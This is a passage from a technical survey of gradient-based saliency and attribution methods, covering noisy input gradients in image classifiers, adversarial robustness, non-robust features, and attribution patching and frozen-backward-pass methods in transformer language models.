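They then followed the gradient backwards through Inception V4, a large ImageNet classifier. The gradient on the background was fairly small near the output and grew towards the pixels. They attribute this growth to repeated multiplication across layers. But multiplication also enlarges the gradient on the object, so it doesn't by itself explain why the background gradient grows faster.

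Their remedy, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, changes the backward pass. At every ReLU, it lets the gradient through only if the neuron's activity times the incoming gradient exceeds a threshold, set for each layer as a percentile. Most comparisons used the 98th percentile, so only about 2% of the units pass anything on. The maps had less total variation and put less weight on the background than those of other methods, even after they thinned the other maps to a similar degree. But the result is no longer the derivative of the score. A clean RectGrad map shows that deleting weak contributions removes noise, but not whether those contributions were irrelevant or just small.

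### Adversarial training cleans the map

The strongest evidence that the noise belongs to the learned function is that it changes when the function changes and the method stays the same. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared networks trained ordinarily with networks trained adversarially. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels by ordinary backpropagation, and only clipped extreme values and rescaled it for display. The maps of the ordinary networks looked very noisy, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features of the object.

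The attacker could change each value in a CIFAR-10 training image by up to 4 of the 255 brightness steps. On a version of ImageNet with related classes merged into a few broad ones, the limit was 0.005 of the brightness range, or about 1.3 steps. Both ImageNet networks were ResNet-50s with the same ReLUs, strides and skip connections, so neither the architecture nor backpropagation forces a map to look like static. The architecture can still make static more likely.

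Tsipras and colleagues judged the maps by eye and called this part of their work exploratory, but the effect has appeared with other training methods. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found it with randomized smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its predictions over noisy copies of the input. When they changed an image's pixels step by step to raise a class score, a robust network produced something that resembled the class, while an ordinary network produced a grainy version of the starting image. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the converse. They trained classifiers to have gradients that match human perception, and the classifiers became more robust to attack.

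### What the network gives up

A simple example from Tsipras and colleagues shows how a noisy map can accurately describe a model. Each data point belongs to class +1 or −1. One input equals the class with probability 0.95. The other d inputs are normal random values with variance 1 and mean η times the class, where η is small, so each is only weakly related to the class.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak input has the right sign 51.2% of the time. The average of all the weak inputs has mean 0.03 and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak inputs and become more accurate than one that uses only the strong input. If an attacker shifts every weak input by 0.06 against the class, the mean becomes −0.03 and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong input stays 95% accurate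 under the same attack.

A linear classifier's input gradient is its weight vector. The accurate classifier's gradient map is spread over 10,000 inputs, while the robust classifier's has a single bright entry. If some of the inputs' weak relationships to the label are positive and others negative, in no particular order across the image, the accurate classifier's map looks like static, but every entry in it contributes to the decision.

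Tsipras and colleagues found a similar difference in linear classifiers trained to distinguish handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the digit, whereas adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation was below a threshold. They note that chance correlations in limited data can also produce such weights, so some of the weights may not help classify new images.

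If the noise reflects useful features, training that produces cleaner maps should lower accuracy. With full training sets, the accuracy of the adversarially trained networks on unaltered images fell as the attacker's limit grew. But *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports that adversarial training with a low limit gives perceptually aligned gradients while keeping test accuracy comparable to that of ordinary training. Much of the visible noise therefore seems to be removable with little loss of accuracy, so it more likely comes from irrelevant features than from useful ones. The decline in accuracy at higher limits suggests that some of what adversarial training removes is useful.

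### Measuring the match between image and map

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, replaced judgement by eye with a number. For an image x and the gradient g of the predicted class's logit, the alignment is

α(x) = |x · g| / ‖g‖.

In a linear classifier with two classes and no bias, the input gradient is the weight vector w, and the distance from an image x to the decision boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖. This distance is the size of the smallest change that can flip the prediction. For an image with the two pixel values (3, 4), the alternating weights (1, −1) give a distance of |3 − 4|/√2, or about 0.7. The weights (3, 4) give 5, the largest possible value. The linear classifier that is most robust on an image therefore has a gradient map that is a copy of the image, up to scale.

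Deep networks satisfy this only approximately. A ReLU network's logit equals x · g plus a term from the biases, and the distance to the boundary also depends on the gradient of the nearest competing class. Etmann and colleagues derive upper bounds that contain these extra terms, so a robust network tends to have high alignment only if the terms are small.

A pretrained ResNet-50 was fine-tuned on ImageNet with a penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient instead of adversarial training, at penalty strengths from 10⁴ to 10⁷. Each resulting network was tested with three attacks on 1,000 images. The median alignment rose steadily with the median size of the change needed to flip the prediction. In 16 networks trained on MNIST, it rose at first and then levelled off.

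Within a single ImageNet network, however, Etmann and colleagues saw no correlation between an image's alignment and the robustness of its prediction, although the correlation was strong on MNIST. A clean map on one photograph therefore doesn't show that the prediction for that photograph is hard to flip. They attribute the difference between the datasets to the stronger nonlinearity of ImageNet classifiers. As the penalty grew, the alignment term's share of one of their upper bounds rose from below 0.55 to almost 0.85, so they suspect that the penalty also makes the networks more nearly linear. If so, the gradient should also change less between nearby inputs, and the penalty would reduce both spatial noise and local fluctuation. They didn't measure how the gradient changes near an image.

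Alignment between the gradient and the image is an indirect measure of spatial noise. Adding pixel noise to the gradient increases its norm but hardly changes its inner product with a smooth photograph, so alignment falls. Alignment is also low when the gradient is smooth but looks different from the image.

### Why networks ignore some directions and not others

Gradient penalties and adversarial training treat all directions in input space alike, yet the resulting networks are far less sensitive to some changes to an image than to others. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain this with the data manifold, the thin set of realistic images within the space of all possible pixel values. A small change is on-manifold if it leads to another realistic image and off-manifold if it is perpendicular to all such changes.

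Suppose that two neighbouring pixels always have equal brightness in the data. The manifold is then the line x₁ = x₂. The score

S = 5x₁ − 3x₂

equals 2x₁ on every real image, and so does S = x₁ + x₂. The two functions make the same predictions on the data but have the gradients (5, −3) and (1, 1). The gradient (5, −3) is the sum of (1, 1), which lies along the manifold, and (4, −4), which is perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part has no effect on any real image, but it accounts for 32/34, or 94%, of the gradient's squared length, and it makes the map alternate from pixel to pixel.

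Adding a penalty on the squared length of the gradient removes the difference between the two weights. The classification loss fixes their sum at about 2, because changing the sum would change the predictions, but only the penalty acts on their difference. The size of the on-manifold part of the gradient is therefore a trade-off between the penalty and the classification loss, while the off-manifold part can shrink without raising the classification loss.

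Srinivas and colleagues also prove that, for very small normal noise, the off-manifold share of the gradient's squared length equals the share of the mean squared change in the output that the off-manifold part of the noise causes on its own. This is because a small input change u changes the output by g · u, where g is the gradient. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the average of (g · u)² is σ²‖g‖² for all the noise and σ²‖g_off‖² for the off-manifold part alone. In the example, both shares are 94%. A map can thus lie close to the manifold only if the network is relatively insensitive to off-manifold noise.

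They tested this on ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, trained with increasing amounts of several kinds of robustness training and ten random starts. An autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, provided an estimate of the manifold's directions. The results followed the same course for each kind of training:

- With little or no robustness training, the networks were more sensitive to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones.
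- With more of it, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant.
- With too much, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply.

They also compared the gradients with a diffusion model's estimate of how to change a picture to make it more probable. A diffusion model is a type of image generator. The gradients matched this estimate best at an intermediate amount of robustness training, and the match got worse with too much training. Networks trained on small ImageNet images showed the same pattern.

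In another test, the letter A was added to MNIST digits as a distraction that carries no information about the digit. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network.

This account also applies to Kim and colleagues' patch. The patch is the same in every image, so changing it moves the input off the data manifold, and ordinary training leaves the network's response to that change largely unconstrained. A gradient penalty should therefore remove the patch from the map with little loss of accuracy, but neither group tested this.

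The evidence has two weak points. Srinivas and colleagues have not rigorously proved that robustness training works this way in deep networks, and offer only the argument about the loss and the proof for linear models. Their manifold is also the one that an autoencoder learned, so fine texture that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct counts as off-manifold, even if it occurs in real photographs and helps to identify the class.

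### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such patterns exist. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to the image. A useful feature that fails under attack is non-robust. Training for accuracy does not distinguish between the two kinds, so a classifier will use both.

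In their most striking experiment, they change a photograph of, say, a dog imperceptibly until an ordinary classifier takes it for a cat, then label it "cat". They do this for a whole training set, so that all the labels look wrong to a person, and train a new network on it. This network classifies unaltered test images well. Only the changes connect the training images with their labels, so the changes must contain patterns typical of real cats.

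In one version of the dataset, the new label is random. In another, it depends on the old one, so every dog image might be relabelled as a cat. The visible features in this second version consistently point to the wrong class for the test images, but networks can still learn the non-robust features, as *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) notes.

Ilyas and colleagues also altered an unrelated photograph until it produced nearly the same activity in the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network as a given training image did. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on such images had good accuracy both on normal images and under attack. When they used an ordinary network to make the images, the new classifier was accurate on normal images but had almost no robustness. This suggests that robustness depends on the features available in the data as well as on the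 training method.

The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is the best evidence that some of the noise in saliency maps describes the model. An attacker finds imperceptible changes to an image by following the input gradient of an ordinary network, and another network trained on images with these changes learned something about real cats. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanation methods hide features the model uses when they impose human expectations on a map. This objection applies to averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and would also apply to low-pass filtering the gradient.

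The experiment doesn't show how much of a typical map consists of such features. An attack follows the gradient over many steps towards a chosen class, and the sum of those steps can contain a useful pattern along with any amount of useless noise. The new network would learn only the useful pattern.

Later papers qualify the account. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* distinguishes changes that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that adversarial examples without useful features exist. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features respond to small patterns tied to visible, robust ones, so these features may be easier to interpret than perturbations make them look. By contrast, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes non-robust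 features as noise-like and meaningless to people.

Separately trained networks see the same data, so they should learn many of the same features. Ilyas and colleagues use this to explain why an attack on one network often fools another. Yet Woerl and colleagues found that the gradient maps of separately trained copies agreed only weakly. The shared part could reflect common features, but the larger part is specific to each copy. That part might come from blind spots, from leftover initial weights, or from each copy using different weak features out of the many available. In the last case, each map would accurately describe its own copy even though the maps disagree.

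### Adding one function to all logits

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) presents the most direct challenge to reading maps as descriptions of the model. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding any function g(x) of the input to every logit does not change the predicted probabilities, but it adds ∇g to the gradient of each logit.

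Suppose a model has two input pixels and two classes, with logits f₁ = x₁ and f₂ = x₂, and we add g = −3x₁ + 5x₂ to both logits. For the image (1, 0.5), the values are as follows.

| | Original network | After adding g |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of class 1 | x₁ = 1 | −2x₁ + 5x₂ = 0.5 |
| Logit of class 2 | x₂ = 0.5 | −3x₁ + 6x₂ = 0 |
| Probability of class 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Gradient of logit 1 | (1, 0) | (−2, 5) |
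| Gradient of logit 1 minus logit 2 | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |

The original map for class 1 marks only the first pixel. The new one marks mainly the second and gives the first the opposite sign, although the two networks make the same predictions on every image. An irregular linear g would add static to every map, a rapidly fluctuating g would make the gradients at nearby inputs differ, and a g that depended on the random initialization would add variation between runs. All three kinds of noise can therefore appear in logit gradients without changing the predictions.

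*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) modified a pretrained VGG19 by adding the same amount to every logit. The amount depended on the units in one corner of the last pooling layer. The probabilities stayed the same, but the heatmaps of Grad-CAM, which uses the gradients of logits, changed radically.

Both results show only what is possible, and training with the usual loss works against a large common function. The loss gradient for the final-layer weights of class c is (p_c − y_c)h, where p_c is the predicted probability, y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and h is the activity of the previous layer. The p_c and the y_c each sum to 1 over the classes, so these gradients sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the class weight vectors, and weight decay shrinks it towards zero. Once the sum is zero, each logit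 equals the average of its differences from all the logits, plus a constant. Its gradient then depends only on these differences, which also determine the predictions. The cancellation isn't exact with optimizers that rescale each weight's update separately.

Adding a common function to every logit does not change the gradients of logit differences or of the loss. In the example, the loss gradient for class 1 is −0.38 × (1, −1) in both networks. Tsipras and colleagues displayed loss gradients, so a common function cannot explain why adversarial training made their maps less noisy. Etmann and colleagues used logit gradients for their main measure, but their observations also held for the difference between the logits of the two competing classes.

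Loss gradients can also be misleading, because a tiny change to the loss function can change them greatly. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, rapidly oscillating function, ε sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss of a one-pixel input changes by at most 0.001, but its derivative can change by 10. The oscillation repeats every 0.0006, less than a sixth of one brightness step. In this extreme case, the gradient varies widely between nearby inputs for reasons unrelated to the decision. Measurements are needed to tell whether trained classifiers come close to it.

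### Removing pixels and retraining

If individual logit gradients could be anything, it is puzzling that those of ordinary networks have any structure. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier's logits implicitly describe how probable an image is within each class, and that gradient maps look better when this description is closer to the real data. They trained four ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100. The maps were cleanest for the network trained to improve the description, which had an accuracy of 72.2%, and for one trained with a penalty on the length of its logit gradient, which had 76.6%. They were noisiest for the network trained to worsen the description, which had 74.9%. The ordinary network had the highest accuracy, 78.0%, and its maps were in between.

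They then replaced the pixels that each map ranked least important with the image's mean value and recorded how well accuracy held up. The cleaner maps did best, and they even did better than the ordinary network's own map at finding that network's unimportant pixels. The ordinary network's own gradient gives its derivatives exactly, so the test must measure something else. Replacing many pixels is a large change, and a map that shows where the object is may predict its effect better than exact derivatives can.

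Another problem with pixel removal is that the altered images look unlike anything in the training data, so accuracy may fall even if the missing pixels were unimportant. Sara Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed retraining the network on the altered images. In their Remove and Retrain test, accuracy should fall quickly when the top pixels of a good ranking are removed. In Keep and Retrain, accuracy should stay high when only those pixels remain.

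Kim and colleagues ran both tests on CIFAR-10. For each method, they altered 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels and trained three networks per setting. The removal score is the area under the accuracy curve and the keeping score is the area above it, so lower is better in both columns.

| Ranking of pixels | Remove and Retrain | Keep and Retrain |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| Plain gradient | 0.557 | 0.446 |
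| SmoothGrad | 0.554 | 0.444 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.543 | 0.419 |
| Gradient times input | 0.541 | 0.418 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.552 | 0.393 |
| RectGrad | 0.539 | 0.338 |

For this network, the plain gradient was no better than a random ranking at locating information about the class, and averaging it over noisy copies barely helped. The differences in the removal column are small and the scores have no uncertainty estimates, but the gradient ties with chance in both columns.

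A map can do badly on the remove-and-retrain test and still be right about the network. Suppose two pixels are always equal and the network uses only the first, with gradient (2, 0). The map correctly ranks the first pixel highest. If we remove that pixel from all images and retrain, the new network uses the second one instead and loses no accuracy, so the ranking fails the test. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are nearly equal, and a retrained network can often recover a missing pixel from those around it. Scattered pixels are easier to recover than a solid block of the same size, so the test favours compact maps over speckled ones, even when every speck marks a pixel that the original network used.

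## Input gradients in transformers

Most of the measurements so far come from convolutional networks, but today's language models and many image classifiers are transformers. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, and represents each one as a vector called its embedding. Each block adds to every vector the output of an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and the output of a small network called the MLP, which processes each token separately. Both additions are skip connections, and a normalization layer usually comes before the attention layer and before the MLP. A word can't be changed by a tiny amount, so the input gradient for text is the gradient with respect to the embeddings.

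### The derivative of one attention head

An attention layer consists of several heads. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, write a head as a weighted average of the token vectors x_i:

y_j = Σ_i p_ij x_i, where p_ij = exp(q_ij) / Σ_k exp(q_kj) and q_ij = x_iᵀ M x_j.

The score q_ij measures how well token i's key matches token j's query. M is a learned matrix, and the softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to one. Another matrix usually multiplies the result, but it is linear and can be treated as the next layer.

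The input enters this formula twice, through the vectors and through the weights. If the scores change by dq_ij, the softmax changes each weight by p_ij (dq_ij − Σ_k p_kj dq_kj). Substituting this gives

dy_j = Σ_i p_ij dx_i + Σ_i p_ij (x_i − y_j) dq_ij.

For two different tokens i and j, the derivative is therefore

∂y_j/∂x_i = p_ij [I + (x_i − y_j)(M x_j)ᵀ],

where I is the identity matrix. When i = j, there is an additional term C_j M for the change in the query, where C_j is the covariance matrix of the token vectors under the weights p_ij.

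The identity term multiplies the gradient by the attention weight, much as a ReLU multiplies it by 0 or 1, except that the weight can be anything in between. The other terms describe how attention moves to other tokens. They vanish if the head attends to a single token, or if all the tokens it attends to are the same. Consistent with this, *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (2022) found that the gradients of the queries quickly became small compared with those of the values (the vectors being averaged) as the tokens became more correlated.

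With two tokens, the attention weight of one is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the difference between their scores. This S-shaped curve is also the slope of softplus, the rounded ReLU, with β set by how fast s changes with the input. Attention therefore has no sharp borders like those between the linear regions of a ReLU network. But a head with large learned weights can switch from one token to another over a very short distance, so the gradient can still be unstable between nearby inputs.

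### What the other components predict

The usual activation functions in the MLP, GELU and SiLU, are also rounded. GELU multiplies its input a by the probability that a standard normal value is below a, and its slope rises from about 0 to about 1, mostly between a = −1.5 and a = 1.5. At a = 0, it rises as steeply as the slope of softplus with β ≈ 3. In wide random networks, such rounding makes the gradient change less between nearby inputs. It should also reduce spatial noise, but the only evidence from vision transformers is slightly against this, since the ReLU version tested by Mehrpanah and colleagues had smoother maps.

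Layer normalization (LayerNorm) subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Unlike batch normalization in training, it uses no statistics from other inputs. It therefore doesn't subtract what different inputs have in common, and it should not drive nearby inputs apart as centring across inputs does in deep feedforward networks.

A transformer with 32 blocks has 64 normalized residual branches. For that many branches, the resnet calculation with β = 1 gives a gradient correlation of about 0.14 between unrelated inputs. This is only a rough guess, because the calculation assumes random weights, ReLU branches and a co-active fraction of a quarter, and leaves out attention.

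No published study appears to have measured how gradient correlation changes with depth in trained transformers. Balduzzi and colleagues used ReLU networks without attention, and *Signal Propagation in Transformers* measures the size of gradients, which can stay constant while their correlation disappears.

### Patches and vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and multiplies the pixels of each patch by the same matrix to get an embedding. In the backward pass, the gradient within a patch is a sum of that matrix's rows, or filters, weighted by the embedding's gradient. If the patches are two pixels wide, the filters are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and two neighbouring patches have the embedding gradients (2, 1) and (2, −1), the pixel derivatives are 3, 1, 1 and 3. The texture within each patch comes from the filters. The derivatives on either side of the border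 are equal in this example, but the gradient need not be smooth across patches.

Muzellec and colleagues found that removing high frequencies from the gradient helped less on a vision transformer than on ResNet50. They attribute this to the transformer's lack of max-pooling and strides. That is not quite accurate, because cutting an image into patches is the same operation as a convolution whose stride equals its filter size. But a standard vision transformer does this only once, whereas a typical convolutional classifier shrinks its grid five times.

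Filtering also helped some methods more than others. It raised faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.17 for SmoothGrad and from 0.05 to 0.10 for guided backpropagation, but only by 0.01, to 0.10, for the plain gradient. Gradient times input stayed at 0.16. In the Taylor test, heavily filtered gradients again predicted the output far better than shuffled or zero gradients. So high frequencies do not seem to be the main reason the plain gradient scores poorly on this network.

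Muzellec and colleagues also measured how far a map moved when they added random noise to the image. The distance was 0.67 for ResNet50, 0.06 for the vision transformer and 0.00007 for ConvNeXt. The ConvNeXt distance is so small that the measure probably depends on the overall size of the gradient. Comparing it between networks is therefore misleading, and the vision transformer's gradient may not be more stable than ResNet50's. Their layer-by-layer spectra cover only ResNet50 and VGG16, so it is not known where in a vision transformer fine detail enters the gradient.

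### Testing gradients against interventions

Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers can replace an internal activation. For example, the prompt "Then, Tom and Anna went to the shop. Tom gave a book to" should continue with "Anna". In activation patching, researchers run the model on this prompt and on a version with the names swapped, copy one component's activation from the swapped run into the original run, and measure how the output changes.

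Each component needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate,

(a′ − a) · ∇M(a),

where a is the original activation, a′ is the replacement and M is the output measure, such as the difference between the logits of the two names. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every component.

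Kramár and colleagues found that the estimate can miss important components in two ways. One occurs when the softmax is saturated. In the two-token example, if the score difference is 6, the attention weight is 0.9975 and its derivative is 0.0025. If patching changes the difference to −6, the weight falls by 0.995, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.03. Their fix computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. This accounted for most of the improvement on one task in Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters.

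The other problem is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output, through the skip path, and its indirect effect, through later layers. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1, and overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 11% brings the estimated total to about zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates.

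### Fluctuation and approximation error

Authors often attribute such errors to noisy gradients. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) cites the shattered-gradients work of Balduzzi and colleagues to explain why gradient-based methods are unreliable in large networks. But shattering means that the gradient varies between nearby inputs, and attribution patching can fail even when the gradient is stable, because it extrapolates one gradient over a large change. In the saturated head, the gradient near s = 6 changes by only about 1% when s changes by 0.01, yet the estimate is wrong by a factor of more than 30.

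The true effect of replacing an activation a with a′ is the average gradient along the straight line from a to a′, multiplied by δ = a′ − a. Attribution patching uses the gradient at a instead of this average, so its error is δ multiplied by the difference between the two. If the gradient fluctuates rapidly around a steady value, averaging it over a small neighbourhood of a removes most of the error. If it drifts slowly from one value to another, only averaging over the whole line helps.

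Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, approximate the error by

½ δᵀ H δ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives at the starting point, which measures how fast the gradient is changing there. They add this term to the estimate, either once or in five steps along the line. The following errors are averages over the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Names" is the task from the example above, and "facts" tests factual recall.

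| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected once | Corrected in five steps | Gradient averaged over ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

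In the first three rows, the gradient must change fairly smoothly along the line. If it resembled white noise, its initial rate of change could not be used to predict its values further along, and the single correction would not help. This is the closest thing to evidence against severe shattering in trained transformers, though it concerns gradients with respect to attention head outputs, not the input, and only one direction per patch.

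The results on the factual tasks are harder to interpret. Averaging the gradient over enough points must give the exact effect, so an error of 64% after ten points is surprising. The gradient might change sharply in short stretches between the points, or the comparison might contain some other mismatch, and these figures are consistent with either explanation.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) offers further evidence that the error is not random. It reports, using GPT-2 as an illustration, that a few components carry most of the error and that each component's error is consistent across prompts of the same task. Random error would more likely vary between prompts. Because the errors are consistent, one can measure a few components exactly and use their errors to correct the others.

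### Freezing parts of the backward pass

Some methods still use a single backward pass but treat certain factors as constants, so that no gradient flows through them. The forward pass stays the same.

Treating the length in a normalization layer as a constant when computing the gradient can give a better estimate of a patch's effect. Suppose a layer divides the vector (3, 1) by its length, √10, and a patch replaces the 3 with −3. The length stays the same, so the first output goes from 0.95 to −0.95, a change of −1.90. The ordinary derivative of this output is only 0.032, because increasing the 3 also increases the length, which cancels most of the effect. Multiplying this derivative by the input change of −6 gives a predicted change of −0.19, a tenth of the true change. With the length held constant, the derivative is 1/√10, or 0.316, and the prediction is exact.

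Freezing can make the prediction worse. If the patch replaces the 3 with a 6, the first output rises by 0.04. The ordinary gradient predicts a rise of 0.09, and the frozen one predicts 0.95. Freezing works well when a patch changes a vector's direction but roughly preserves its length, which is plausible when the patch swaps one name for another.

Ali and colleagues justify freezing by a different criterion, conservation, which requires the importance scores of the inputs to add up to the output. They study gradient times input, which multiplies each derivative by the value of its input. For LayerNorm, the total importance shrinks by the factor

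1 − Var / (ε + Var),

where Var is the variance of the vector and ε is the same kind of tiny constant as in batch normalization. With Var = 1 and ε = 0.00001, only about a hundred-thousandth of the importance survives. For attention, multiplying the derivative by the inputs gives y_j plus twice the covariance between the scores and the token vectors, and the extra term breaks conservation. Freezing the standard deviation in LayerNorm and the attention weights p_ij restores it in both layers.

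They tested each change separately on film-review classifiers. In one test, they replaced every word with an unknown-word token, restored the real words in order of importance and recorded the probability of the correct class (higher is better). In another, they removed the least important words first and recorded the squared change in the logits (lower is better).

| Frozen in the backward pass | IMDB, restoring | SST-2, restoring | IMDB, removing | SST-2, removing |
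|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.87 | 2.10 |
| Attention weights | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.77 | 2.02 |
| LayerNorm | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.69 | 1.78 |
| Both | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.65 | 1.56 |

Most of the gain comes from LayerNorm, and freezing attention alone even made the first score slightly worse.

RelP, the method of Jafari and colleagues, applies similar rules to attribution patching. It freezes the denominator in normalization layers and the factor that GELU or SiLU multiplies its input by, and it halves the gradient where an MLP multiplies two activations together. They did not freeze attention in their experiments. They compared attribution patching and RelP with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts for the names task. The table gives the correlation with the true effects, first for attribution patching and then for RelP. The residual stream is the running sum on the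 skip path.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

RelP was better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the eight models. Its advantage was largest for MLP outputs, where the ordinary gradient was almost useless in GPT-2 Large. Both methods did much worse in Qwen2-7B, the largest model, so the frozen rules don't remove every source of error. A correlation is also unaffected by the scale of the estimates and can depend heavily on a few large values.

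Researchers don't agree on how to handle attention. *HiLRP* (2026), a method for vision transformers, freezes the attention weights along with the LayerNorm denominator and GELU. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) instead extends the propagation rules to attention. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that AttnLRP's softmax rule, when rewritten in terms of gradient times input, is the ordinary softmax derivative. If the weights are frozen, a token that matters only by directing a head's attention elsewhere gets no importance through that head.

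Changing the backward pass can also make the estimates worse. Zhang and Wang tested GIM, a method meant to correct the gradient's bias at the softmax. For individual attention heads, it was significantly less accurate than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On the names task with GPT-2, GIM's error was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for attribution patching. They point out that GIM is designed to find the right connections between components rather than the effect of each component. They did not test RelP, so it's unclear whether frozen rules work better than Zhang and Wang's second-order correction.

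*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes RelP's score as a gradient through a replacement model with the same forward pass but a different backward pass, so the score is not the derivative of the original network. In the normalization example, the frozen value of 0.316 correctly predicts the effect of replacing 3 with −3 but overstates the effect of a tiny change by a factor of ten.
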